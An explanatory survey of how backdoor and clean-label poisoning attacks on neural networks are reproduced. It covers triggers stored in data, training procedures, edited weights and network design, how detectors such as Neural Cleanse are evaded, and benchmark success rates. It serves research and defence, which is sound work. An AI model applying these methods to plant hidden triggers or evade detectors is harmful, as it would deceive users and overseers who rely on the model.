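# Reproducing backdoor attacks by retraining: why results from released model weights may not carry over

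## What a backdoor attack is and what it means to reproduce one

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour, chosen by the attacker, that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a text prompt. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives an early and much-used example of a road-sign classifier that reads signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it has a special sticker on it. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes, so an owner who tests the model in the usual way sees nothing wrong.

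In most attacks, the hidden behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights usually start out random and the examples arrive in random order, so two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. Many published claims about backdoors (how often one activates, whether it survives further training, whether a detector finds it) rest on measurements of a single trained model. Whether a second team that repeats the training would get the same results depends on exactly what it repeats.

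### A worked case

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. An attacker takes 2,500 of the training images, pastes the same small patch on each, and changes their labels to class 0, airplane. These are the poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is 5%. Someone then trains a classifier in the ordinary way on these and the other 47,500 images, which are unchanged.

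The training procedure has no special rule for the patch. It penalises the model for labelling a patched frog or ship anything other than "airplane", and the patch is the one thing those images have in common. The easiest way to fit the 2,500 false labels is to associate the patch with "airplane". The model learns the normal task from the clean images at the same time.

Two numbers describe the result. In their definitions, f is the trained model, D is the test set of images x with true labels y, t is the attacker's target class, and T(x) is the image x with the patch added. **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

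$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$$\text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \frac{1}{|D_{y\neq t}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D,\; y\neq t}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x))=t]$$

The second sum runs over the 9,000 test images that do not show airplanes. If airplanes were included, a model with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 10%, because it correctly labels patched airplanes as airplanes. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, define ASR as the share of triggered test samples that the model assigns to the target class, and do not mention this exclusion. Two teams can therefore follow the same definition and report different ASRs for the same model. A backdoor that works on half of the 9,000 images scores 50% by the formula above and roughly 55% if airplanes are included.

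*BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Wu, Chen and colleagues, adds a third metric, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to their true class. A fall in ASR can mean that the model recognises the patched frog again or that it now mistakes the frog for a truck, and robust accuracy distinguishes the two.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet18, a common image network with 18 layers, from random weights for 200 passes over the data. They used a patch trigger, poisoned 5% of the examples and set class 0 as the target. The backdoored model classified 94.5% of the 10,000 test images correctly, compared with 94.7% for a model they trained without poison, a difference of 20 images. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100%.

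Both formulas contain f, so both numbers describe one trained model. Another run of the same recipe gives a different f and could give different numbers. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained this recipe with four more seeds (the seed fixes the random choices of a run), clean accuracy and ASR changed by less than half a percentage point. This result is for patch triggers at this dose on this network.

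### Three ways to check a published result

The easiest way to check a reported ASR of 100% is to download the released checkpoint, which contains the trained weights, and run it on the patched test images. Tajalli and colleagues have put their backdoored ResNet18 models online, along with the poisoned data for three of their four datasets, so others can check their study this way. A match confirms that the authors measured correctly and that a model with this backdoor exists. Other researchers can also run a detector on the checkpoint or train it further. None of this shows how the authors arrived at those weights. The checkpoint would give the same ASR whether it came from the first training run or the fortieth, and anything a detector finds in it is, so far, a fact about that one file.

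Rerunning the original code produces new weights, so it tests the recipe, and the results will differ a little. The instructions for *CatBack* (2025), an attack on models that work with tables of data, are unusually explicit that "reproducible" means numbers in a close range, not identical results. They fix the version of every software library but let an evaluator install the latest versions if the old ones cause trouble, so even "the same code" can run on different software. A successful rerun shows that the recipe, as coded, plants the backdoor more than once. It also repeats every mistake in the code, such as counting airplanes in the ASR.

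How much of the attack a rerun covers depends on where it begins. Pasting a patch on 2,500 images takes seconds, but some attacks compute their poison through a long optimisation that has random choices of its own. One of these, FLIP, changes only the labels, and it has to train "expert" models that carry the backdoor before it can choose which labels to change. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tests defences against four FLIP attacks, and its authors released the poisoned labels for three of them. Anyone can train a fresh model on those three label sets with little compute, but for the fourth, a new team has to train the experts first. Training on the released labels tests whether those labels backdoor a new model. Testing whether FLIP reliably finds such labels requires rerunning the whole attack, including the expert training. The public poisoning benchmark that Schwarzschild,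 Goldblum and colleagues maintain requires entrants to host their poisoned datasets online, so that others can corroborate a score without making new poison.

The third way is to rebuild the attack from the paper alone, which is sometimes the only option. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes the attack pipeline, the definitions and the evaluation procedure, and leaves the rest to "qualified researchers". No full release of its training artifacts, models or datasets is planned, partly because a working backdoored model could help attackers. If a rebuild works, it is the best evidence of the three, because it shows that the paper's description is enough to reproduce the attack and that the result did not depend on an accident in the original code.

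A failed rebuild is much harder to interpret. The claim may be false, the paper may omit a setting that matters, or the second team may have made an error. Wu and colleagues left some attacks and defences out of BackdoorBench because these had too many steps and adjustable settings to implement with confidence. Even a network's name does not fully specify it. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* that open-source projects define the standard ResNet in several ways, with small changes that can shift its performance away from the published figures.

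### Two questions behind "retraining from scratch"

Papers on backdoors use the phrase "retraining from scratch" for two experiments that have little in common.

Retraining can refer to two different experiments. In one, a researcher trains a new model from random weights on the poisoned data and tests whether the attack works again. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses this sense when it describes its attack as effective against networks "trained from scratch". In the other, a researcher takes a model that already has a backdoor, resets its weights to random values, trains it on clean data, and tests whether the backdoor is still there. Bober-Irizar and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 image classifier, in which they had planted backdoors with success rates above 90%. After they reset the weights and trained the network on a dataset of faces, the patch backdoor's trigger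 affected it no more than it affected a model that had never had a backdoor.

That outcome is expected, because the backdoor was in the weights and the experiment deleted them. A backdoor that the attacker builds into the network's design does survive, and their paper takes its title from this exception. Much the same happens in distillation, where the old model serves as a teacher and a new network learns to copy its outputs on clean images. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, measured an ASR of 99.11% for the patch attack in the teacher and 0.11% in the student. The student never saw a patched image, so it never learned to copy the teacher's response to one. Their own attack gets around this by using a trigger pattern that already occurs in clean images, and it kept an ASR above 96% in the same student network.

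A patch backdoor can return at full strength in one kind of "retraining from scratch" and disappear in the other, so saying only that it "does not survive retraining" is ambiguous. *BadNets* uses "retrained" in another sense. It reports that a backdoor in a classifier of American road signs persists when the network is "later retrained for another task", here classifying Swedish signs, where the trigger cut accuracy by 25% on average. That retraining starts from the old weights. Reproducing an attack means asking whether the poisoned data and the recipe plant the backdoor again in a new model.

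### Where the training starts

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) sorts earlier poisoning experiments by three starting points for training the new model, and shows how much an attack's success depends on such choices. The distinction is based on the two parts of an image classifier. A long stack of layers turns pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer turns the features into a class.

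With a *frozen feature extractor*, the user takes a trained network and trains only its last layer on data that includes the poison. With *end-to-end fine-tuning*, the user starts from trained weights and updates all of them. With *training from scratch*, every weight starts out random.

An attack can depend by design on the network that training starts from. In the hidden trigger backdoor, the attacker makes faint changes to correctly labelled images until a known network gives them almost the same features as patched images from another class. The patch never appears in the training data. If the feature extractor stays frozen, the two sets of images keep similar features, so a last layer that learns to label one will label the other the same way. A network that starts from random weights learns its own features, and nothing keeps them similar for the two sets. Schwarzschild and colleagues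 measured a success rate of 69% for this attack with a frozen extractor, in a set-up close to the original. Souri and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-18 trained from random weights and got 3.5%, against 78.84% for their own attack, which they designed for that case. The two tests also differ in network and in the number of poisoned examples, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap between 69% and 3.5%, though we would expect a gap of this kind from how the attack works.

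Set-ups differ even within one category. In the original hidden-trigger experiment, the last layer was trained on the same CIFAR-10 images that the rest of the network had already been trained on. People usually reuse a trained network for a new task with new data. A team that tried to reproduce the attack with a new task and new data would be testing something the original experiment did not.

Most research teams cannot afford to train a large language model from random weights, so "retraining" almost always means planting the backdoor again in a public base model, whose trained weights a company or laboratory has released. The researcher fine-tunes the base model on poisoned text, often with LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a study of how to find triggers by inspecting weights,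 takes this approach. Its notebooks train every model anew from a public base checkpoint on a single commodity graphics card, and each notebook explains what every possible outcome would mean before presenting the results.

Repeating an attack by fine-tuning the same base model takes less compute than training from scratch, but it is also a narrower test. Two such runs share all of their starting weights and differ only in details such as the order of the examples and the initial values of any weights added for fine-tuning. They will probably resemble each other more than two networks that began from different random weights. A result that holds across ten seeds on one base model has therefore passed an easier test than one that holds across ten networks trained from different random weights. Moving to another base model changes the recipe more than moving to another seed.

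### Who controls the training run

How much it matters that results may change with retraining depends on the attacker. *BadNets* describes an attacker who delivers a finished model. A user who lacks the computing power to train a network sends the design and data to an outside trainer and gets weights back. The user accepts them if accuracy on held-out data reaches a target. Gu and colleagues let the attacker do anything within that limit, including adding poisoned examples, changing the learning rate, or setting weights by hand. Such an attacker needs only one good model. Bober-Irizar and colleagues imitate this attacker by training 50 models per attack and keeping the best one with acceptable accuracy. Gao and colleagues attribute the near-100% success rates usual in this setting to the attacker's full control over data and training.

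The other attacker can only slip data into someone else's training set, for example by posting images on the web and waiting for a scraper to collect them. Souri and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who knows nothing about the victim's weights, network design or training procedure. The victim trains once from random weights and gives the attacker no feedback, so the attack has to work in a run that the attacker does not control and cannot repeat.

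Many attacks can be carried out either by someone who controls training or by someone who can only plant data, which is one reason the distinction gets lost. The patch attack was first described for an attacker who controls everything, yet Tajalli and colleagues class it among the five of their ten attacks that need access only to the data, since it involves just pasting patches and changing labels. The evidence needed to show that an attack works still depends on the attacker. Wu and colleagues found that the patch attack failed to plant a backdoor in one network, EfficientNet-B3, under the same plain training scheme that worked on others. An attacker who ships models would notice the failure, adjust the settings or pick another network, and ship a model in which the attack worked, whereas an attacker who had only planted data would not find out that it had failed.

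When an attacker distributes a trained model, the released checkpoint is very nearly the attack itself, so testing it answers most of what a user needs to know. An attacker who plants poisoned data instead needs the backdoor to work when strangers train on that data, with networks and settings they choose. A released checkpoint shows the result of only one training run, so only retraining can test whether the attack works in others.

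## Backdoors stored in data, in weights and in the model's design

A team that retrains a model replaces its weights but can reuse the training data, training code and network design. The backdoor reappears in the new model only if something the team reused can produce it. The poisoned images are enough to reproduce the patch attack from *BadNets*. Other attacks depend on an unusual training procedure, hand edits to one model's weights, or an extra component in the network, so a team that reuses only the data will reproduce them partly or not at all.

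### In the training data

The patch attack in the worked case needs no access to the training code or starting weights, so a new network trained on the same 50,000 images should learn the same link between the patch and "airplane".

How strongly a model learns the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen output could depend on where training starts. Many attackers continue training a benign model on poisoned data, which takes less computation than starting from random weights. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used *TrojanZoo*, an open-source platform that runs many attacks and defences under common settings, to test whether starting from a benign model makes attacks stronger. For each attack, they built ten backdoored models per method, tested each model on 100 triggered images and averaged the results.

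| Attack | How it works | ASR, benign model retrained | ASR, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| TrojanNN | Patch pattern chosen to excite particular neurons | 91.5% | 98.9% |
| Reflection Backdoor | Trigger that looks like a reflection of another image | 79.2% | 81.2% |
| Latent Backdoor | Gives triggered images the internal features of the target class | 100% | 100% |
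| IMC | Adjusts trigger and model together | 100% | 100% |

Training from scratch did as well or better in all five cases, and clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points under both methods. Pang and colleagues suggest that retraining confines the search to weights close to the benign model's, while starting from random weights may allow a better solution. These results are evidence against the idea that an attack generally gets weaker when someone trains the network from scratch.

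It is less convincing as evidence that training from scratch is better. The paper gives no spread for these averages. Even if the ten models in a group were identical, testing on 1,000 images would leave a standard error of about two points on the difference between two rates near 75%, and variation between real models would add to it. TrojanNN's gain of 7.4 points probably exceeds that noise, but the reflection attack's gain of 2 points may not. In another table, the paper reports an ASR of 52.1% for the reflection attack in what appears to be the same setting (CIFAR-10, a 3-by-3-pixel trigger at 80% transparency), although the figures for the other four attacks are identical in both tables. This unexplained 27-point difference is far larger than any difference produced by the choice of starting weights.

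The belief that retraining weakens backdoors may come from a different experiment, in which a user fine-tunes a backdoored model on clean data. Pang and colleagues also ran this experiment, and when they updated all the layers, ASR fell from 72.4% to 30.4% for the patch attack and from 91.5% to 27.1% for TrojanNN. Latent Backdoor and IMC, whose designs account for later fine-tuning, still had ASRs of 95.3% and 88.7%. In the comparison of starting points, by contrast, both methods started from a model without a backdoor and trained it on poisoned data.

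Even for a patch attack, the result depends on how the poisoned images are fed to the network, which a copy of the data doesn't reproduce. Networks train on small batches of images, and Pang and colleagues compared three ways of including poisoned images. When they shuffled poisoned and clean images together into one dataset, as an unsuspecting user would, the patch attack reached 59.3%. When they added poisoned images to every batch, it reached 72.4%, the figure in the table above. When they computed a separate penalty for the poisoned images and gave it a weight of 0.01, it reached only 21.6%. The reflection attack varied even more, reaching 46.2%, 79.2% and 18.1% with the same three methods. Shuffling makes the number of poisoned images vary from batch to batch, which Pang and colleagues think hurts training.

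Only someone who controls the training code can put poisoned images in every batch. A team that receives the poisoned images and trains in the ordinary way should therefore expect the lower figure, which would not show that the original result was false.

### In the training procedure

With WaNet, an attack on image classifiers, the procedure matters in a way that ASR does not capture. The trigger is a slight distortion of the whole picture, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet and stretched a little. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) generates one random distortion, called a warp, and applies it to every poisoned image. It poisons 10% of the training images and changes their labels to the target class.

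So far this is an ordinary poisoned dataset, and a network trained on it reaches high clean accuracy and a high ASR. But Nguyen and Tran found that such a network learns to react to small pixel-level traces left by warping rather than to the warp itself, and the detector Neural Cleanse can then catch it. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that pushes any image into that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small patch. For a WaNet model trained in this simple way, a few scattered points were enough to push images into the target class.

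Nguyen and Tran's remedy is to add training examples in what they call the "noise" mode. Another 20% of the images get the warp plus a random disturbance but keep their correct labels. This trains the network to output "airplane" only for one particular warp, rather than for any sign of warping. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model correctly classified 94.15% of clean images and 93.55% of images with a disturbed warp, and had an ASR of 99.55%. Neural Cleanse no longer flagged it, and its anomaly score was lower than that of a clean model.

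If a second team receives only the warped images with the "airplane" label and trains a new network on them together with clean images, it will probably get a backdoor with about the same ASR. A team that measures only ASR and clean accuracy will then report a successful reproduction, but its model will lack the ability to evade detectors that made WaNet notable. The noise images could in principle be released as data too, since each is an altered picture with a label. But their labels are correct, so a release of "the poisoned examples" could easily leave them out.

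Training code avoids this problem, and Nguyen and Tran's is public. Their laboratory, VinAI, lists it as *Warping-based_Backdoor_Attack-release* (2021). There is also some evidence that the full procedure works repeatedly. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a new random warp, and ASR averaged 99.40% with a spread of 0.21 points. Because the warp changed every time, this is a broader test than repeating one attack with new seeds. It measured how often the backdoor activates, but not whether all eight models would have escaped Neural Cleanse.

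Some attacks use no poisoned examples. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) uses the term "code poisoning" for attacks that alter the training program so that it produces a backdoored model from a clean dataset. Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe another attack that changes only the order in which the network sees the images, not the images or their labels. A team that copied the data from either attack but wrote its own training code would get a clean model.

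### In the weights of one model

Hong and colleagues' own attack also requires no training. It directly changes some of the weights of an already trained model so that a trigger in the image activates a chain of neurons leading to the target class. The edits do not require the original training data, and 50 to 250 sample images were enough to guide them. The conventional poisoning attacks they ran for comparison altered 5–20% of the training set. Across four image datasets and four kinds of network, ASR was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by no more than about three points. An edit took a few minutes on a standard network and about an hour on a complex one.

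Resetting the edited model and retraining it on the original data produces a clean model, because the data were always clean. Copying the edits into a network from another training run would not work either, since a neuron in a given position in one network is unlikely to do the same job in the other. Anyone who wants to study this particular backdoor therefore needs the edited checkpoint.

A team can still repeat the method by training or downloading another benign model and editing that one. The outcome then depends on how well the team does the editing, and two published tests found different levels of durability in handcrafted backdoors. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their edited models for five passes over clean data from the same task, and the attack success rate fell by up to about 11 points, compared with up to 16 for models they had backdoored by poisoning. Bober-Irizar and colleagues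 put a handcrafted backdoor into a classifier of German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The backdoor was gone after a single pass, sooner than the one from the patch attack.

The two tests used different networks and data, and changing to a new dataset is harsher than continuing on the old task. Hong and colleagues also included a step that protects the edited weights from fine-tuning. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' version of the attack may have been weaker. On CIFAR-10, the best of their 50 handcrafted models still classified 19.6% of triggered images correctly, while the best patch-attack model classified 10.1% correctly, which is about chance level.

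More recent work on editing weights gives a better idea of how much results vary between attempts. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hide a backdoor in small changes to a trained image classifier and report the mean and standard deviation of ASR over ten seeds. They did this for three networks on three datasets:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | GTSRB (German traffic signs) |
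|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 99.5 ± 0.5% | 75.5 ± 9.4% | 75.0 ± 27.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 ± 7.4% | 80.4 ± 12.3% | 60.8 ± 28.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 99.6 ± 0.3% | 95.5 ± 4.3% | 70.8 ± 23.9% |

The clean models they started from varied much less, with standard deviations in accuracy of at most 0.6 points. The standard deviation of 28.7 points for the ten ResNet-18 models on traffic signs means that at least one was more than 25 points from the mean. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the variation to how strongly the trigger registers in the layers they edited, which depends on several random choices. They add that an attacker can check this beforehand with little computation and reject unfavourable seeds.

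A checkpoint that an attacker releases is probably one of the more successful attempts, so it shows little about how reliable the method is. To measure reliability, a researcher has to repeat the edit on newly trained models. An attack success rate (ASR) of 95% in one paper is compatible with 40% in a replication.

### In the network's design

The exception mentioned in the previous section, a backdoor that survived a complete reset of the weights, is in the code that defines the network. Bober-Irizar and colleagues add a connection from the input image straight to a later layer. Fixed arithmetic along this connection, with no trainable weights, gives almost zero for ordinary images and a very large number for images that contain a small black-and-white checkerboard. The large number outweighs the signals from the rest of the network, and the prediction goes wrong. Since the attacker does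 not know what the other weights will be, the basic version of the attack does not aim at a chosen class, so Bober-Irizar and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy on triggered images instead of ASR.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested this backdoor, a handcrafted one and the patch attack in the experiment that reset a CIFAR-10 classifier and retrained it on faces. The classifier was VGG-11, a standard 11-layer image network, and the faces were clean photographs of 12 celebrities. The researchers trained each kind of model 50 times.

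Retraining removed both the handcrafted backdoor and the patch attack's backdoor, but the architectural backdoor survived. In the network with the altered design, accuracy on triggered images fell about eightfold, to the level of random guessing, and in the paper's examples the network identified every celebrity as Will Smith. Its accuracy on clean photographs was modestly lower. The architectural backdoor also survived retraining from random weights on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs.

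This experiment tests whether retraining removes a backdoor. It does not show whether the poisoned CIFAR-10 images would plant the patch backdoor in a new network, though the comparison by Pang and colleagues suggests that they would. For an architectural backdoor, retraining to remove the backdoor and retraining to reproduce the attack are the same procedure, because ordinary training on clean data produces a working backdoored model. Each of the 50 runs therefore also reproduces the attack.

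Some backdoors of this kind do not survive retraining. If the component that looks for the trigger reads the output of an intermediate layer instead of the image, the attack fails, because the order of that layer's filters changes from one training run to the next, even on the same dataset. If the component reacts to ordinary images during training, the other weights can learn to cancel it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also searched automatically for backdoored designs. A few passes of fine-tuning removed nearly all the backdoors they found, and the exceptions needed triggers with pixel values that real images cannot have.

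Reproducing an architectural backdoor requires the attacker's network code. A team that sees "VGG-11" in the paper and loads the version in a standard library will train a clean model and may wrongly conclude that the attack does not work. The standard version is fine for reproducing a patch attack, because the network learns that backdoor from the data.

The table sets out what a new team needs in each case, and what it can learn by training again.

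| Where the backdoor is stored | What authors must release | What retraining can show |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (patch attack) | The poisoned data, or exact instructions for making them, and how they enter the batches | Whether the data plant the backdoor in new networks, and how strongly |
| Training procedure (WaNet) | The training code and settings | Whether the procedure gives the same ASR and the same resistance to detectors |
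| One model's weights (handcrafted and sparse backdoors) | The checkpoint; to repeat the method, also the editing code | Nothing about that checkpoint; edits to newly trained models show how often the method works |
| Network design (architectural backdoor) | The code that defines the network | Whether the backdoor appears after clean training from new random weights |

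## Poisoned data made for one network and used on another

Any network trained on images of ships that carry a patch and the label "airplane" can learn the patch attack, because only the patch predicts the wrong label. In other attacks every label is correct, and the attacker uses one trained network to compute a faint change to each poisoned image that exploits that network's features. A second team can then train a new network on the complete set of poisoned images and find that the attack doesn't work.

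### Images that collide in feature space

The simplest of these attacks, *feature collision*, has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the strict sense. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. It makes a classifier mislabel one particular test image, the target image, which the attacker never alters. Suppose the target is a certain photograph of an airplane and the attacker wants the label "frog". The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a frog, the base image, and searches for a poisoned image that solves

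$$x_p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

Here x_t is the target image, x_b is the base image, and φ(x) is the list of features that the attacker's network computes for an image x just before its last layer. The first term shrinks as the features of x approach those of the airplane, and the second, weighted by β, shrinks as the pixels of x approach those of the frog. The resulting image has nearly the same features as the airplane but looks like a frog, so a person who checks its label finds it correct.

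If a user trains only the last layer, and it learns to label the poisoned image a frog, it will label the airplane a frog too, because the two images have nearly the same features. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a dog-or-fish classifier with a frozen feature extractor, using a single poisoned image for each of 1,099 target images. The attack worked every time. They warn that a 100% success rate is unusual. Their last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one.

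Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) used the same idea in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, with a patched image in place of the single target:

$$x_p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(T(x_s))\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-x_b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here x_s is an image from the class that the attacker wants to disguise, T pastes the patch on it, and x_b is an image from the class that the network should assign to patched images. The condition on the right limits the change in each pixel value to ε, which was usually 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. At every step the search draws new source images and new patch positions, so that the attack will also work on photographs the attacker has not seen. Saha and colleagues trained the last layer of AlexNet, an older image network, to tell two classes apart. Averaged over ten pairs of classes, accuracy on patched images was 98.7% without poison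 and 43.7% with it.

### Why a new network need not respond

Both formulas use φ, the features of one trained network. A new network learns its own features ψ, and the search does nothing to bring ψ(x_p) close to ψ(x_t). The new network trains on a slightly noisy frog labeled "frog". It can fit that label from the frog alone, and the airplane keeps its own features and class.

The collision can disappear even when training starts from the attacker's own weights. Shafahi and colleagues also fine-tuned all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network on poisoned data. The poisoned image had rotated the boundary between the two classes by 23 degrees on average with a frozen extractor, but the boundary hardly moved when every layer could change. The early layers changed so that the poisoned frog's features moved back among those of the other frogs, while the target airplane's features stayed where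 they were. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and its success rate reached at most 60%.

Saha and colleagues expected the hidden trigger to have the same weakness. They made poison from the features of an earlier layer, then retrained either the last layer or the last three layers from scratch. Accuracy on patched images was 50.4% with one layer retrained and 64.6% with three, so the attack was weaker when more of the network could change. This is weak evidence by itself, because the margins they give, 16 and 18 points, are larger than the 14-point difference.

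Zhu (2019) designed the *convex polytope* attack, in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, for victims whose network the attacker does not know. It has no trigger either. The attacker makes several poisoned images whose features surround those of the target:

$$\phi(x_t)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\phi\!\left(x_p^{(j)}\right),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=1$$

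The weights c_j make the target's features an average of the features of the k poisoned images. If a last layer puts all k images in one class, it must also put every such average, including the target, in that class. The attacker solves the problem for several stand-in networks at once, hoping that the poisoned images will also surround the target in a network outside that set. The guarantee holds for that network only if the poisoned images surround the target there too.

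Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bullseye Polytope* that the search stops as soon as the target is just inside the surrounded region, so a small change in features can put it outside again. Their version puts the target in the middle by fixing every c_j at 1/k, and it skips the slowest step of the calculation. The older method took about 17 hours to make five poisoned images on a graphics card, and theirs was roughly 12 times as fast.

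The *clean-label backdoor* depends much less on the attacker's network. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that adding a patch to correctly labelled images does almost nothing, because a network can recognise the images without it. So they first use a separately trained network to distort each image slightly, which makes it hard to classify, and then add the patch. They designed the attack for networks trained from random weights, which can learn the patch because it is in the training data.

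### Four attacks under one set of tests

Papers had reported these attacks on different networks, datasets and image classes, often with few trials. In 2020, Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four of the attacks, as close to the original set-ups as they could, and ran 100 trials per test. For each trial they drew one of ten trained checkpoints of the network and chose the target image, base class and base images at random. Each trial either succeeded or failed, so "92%" below means that 92 of 100 trials succeeded. The ASR in the worked case is instead a share of test images for one model.

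| Attack | Trigger | Set-up of the baseline | Baseline success | Success from scratch, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | None | AlexNet variant, all layers fine-tuned, 50 poisoned images | 92% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | None | ResNet-18, last layer only, 5 poisoned images | 88% | 0.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 3-by-3 patch | Narrow ResNet from random weights, 500 poisoned images | 86% | 1.00% |
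| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 8-by-8 patch | AlexNet variant, last layer only, 800 poisoned images | 69% | 2.67% |

The figures in the last column come from a common benchmark. Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, limited each pixel change to 8 out of 255, and used a ResNet-18 to make the poison. They then trained a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11 from random weights, 100 times each, and averaged the three success rates. None of the four attacks ever succeeded on the ResNet-18.

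Before that, they had changed one feature of each baseline at a time. Two of the changes concern ordinary training practice. Data augmentation means flipping and cropping the images at random during training, and normalisation means rescaling their pixel values. Adam and SGD are two rules for updating the weights.

| Change from the baseline | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
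|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normalisation and augmentation, with Adam | 42% | 37% | not tested | not tested |
| Normalisation and augmentation, with SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the network | 4% | 88% (as baseline) | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network first trained on other data (CIFAR-100) | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
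| Poison made on one type of network, used on another | 4% | 16% | 86% (as baseline) | 2% |

Augmentation hurt all four attacks. The clean-label and hidden-trigger baselines already used SGD, so the optimiser cannot explain why they fell to 1% and 11%. Turner and colleagues had noted that crops and flips can hide a patch, and suggested repeating it in all four corners. Schwarzschild and colleagues put one patch in one corner, so the 1% is for a version of the clean-label attack that its designers expected augmentation to weaken.

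Schwarzschild and colleagues write that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, but their evidence for this is mixed. With augmentation in both cases, the success rate of convex polytope fell from 37% under Adam to 12% under SGD (their main text gives 19.09% for the SGD figure), while that of feature collision rose from 42% to 51%. The choice of network had a clearer effect. Feature collision dropped to 4% and the hidden trigger attack to 18% on a ResNet-18, which is far more commonly used than the AlexNet variants in the original papers.

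Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested the pairs of classes used in the original papers. Feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials with a frog as the base and an airplane as the target, compared with 92% for random pairs. Convex polytope succeeded in 83% of trials on its original pair, ship and frog, compared with 88% for random pairs. They describe success as changing dramatically with the choice of classes, but with 100 trials the second difference is within chance, and both original pairs were harder than the random ones. Their stronger objection is that the original papers ran only 30 and 50 trials per experiment and used the same trained models each time.

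Some seemingly minor changes had large effects. When the target was a mirror image of the one used to make the poison, feature collision worked in 7% of trials and convex polytope in 40%. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 2% when its patch was replaced with the same-sized design from the hidden-trigger paper. The hidden-trigger attack had a 20% success rate with a 3-by-3 patch. With the poisoning rate held at 1%, increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images lowered convex polytope's success rate from 100% to 26% and raised the clean-label backdoor's from 6% to 92%.

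### How much of the fall comes from retraining

Retraining alone may not explain the gap between 92% and 1.33%. Besides starting from different weights, the from-scratch benchmark has a tighter limit on pixel changes, a 5-by-5 patch for the backdoors, other networks, augmentation, and a different number of poisoned images for three of the four attacks.

Retraining explains none of the fall in the clean-label backdoor's success rate, because Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the baseline from random weights too. Normalisation and augmentation were enough to cut the rate from 86% to 1%. The limit on pixel changes may also matter, since it allows only a very faint patch in the training images.

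Feature collision fell to 4% with a ResNet-18 and to 7% with smaller pixel changes, and in both tests the network still started from trained weights. Either change could account for almost all of the drop to 1.33%. The drops from the single changes add up to far more than 92 points, so the total can't sensibly be divided among the changes.

The benchmark contains a fairer comparison. In its transfer test, the user freezes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a last layer on CIFAR-10, and the attacker knows the frozen network's weights. The limit on pixel changes, the patch size, the augmentation and the 1% poisoning rate are the same as in the from-scratch test. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials in the transfer test and in 3% on a ResNet-18 trained from random weights.

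Even this 82-point gap is not due to the starting weights alone. The transfer test used 2,500 training images, 25 of them poisoned, and trained one layer for 40 passes over the data. The other test used 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and trained all layers for 200 passes. Still, this is the study's best evidence that an attack built on one network's features can work well on that network and almost never on a new one.

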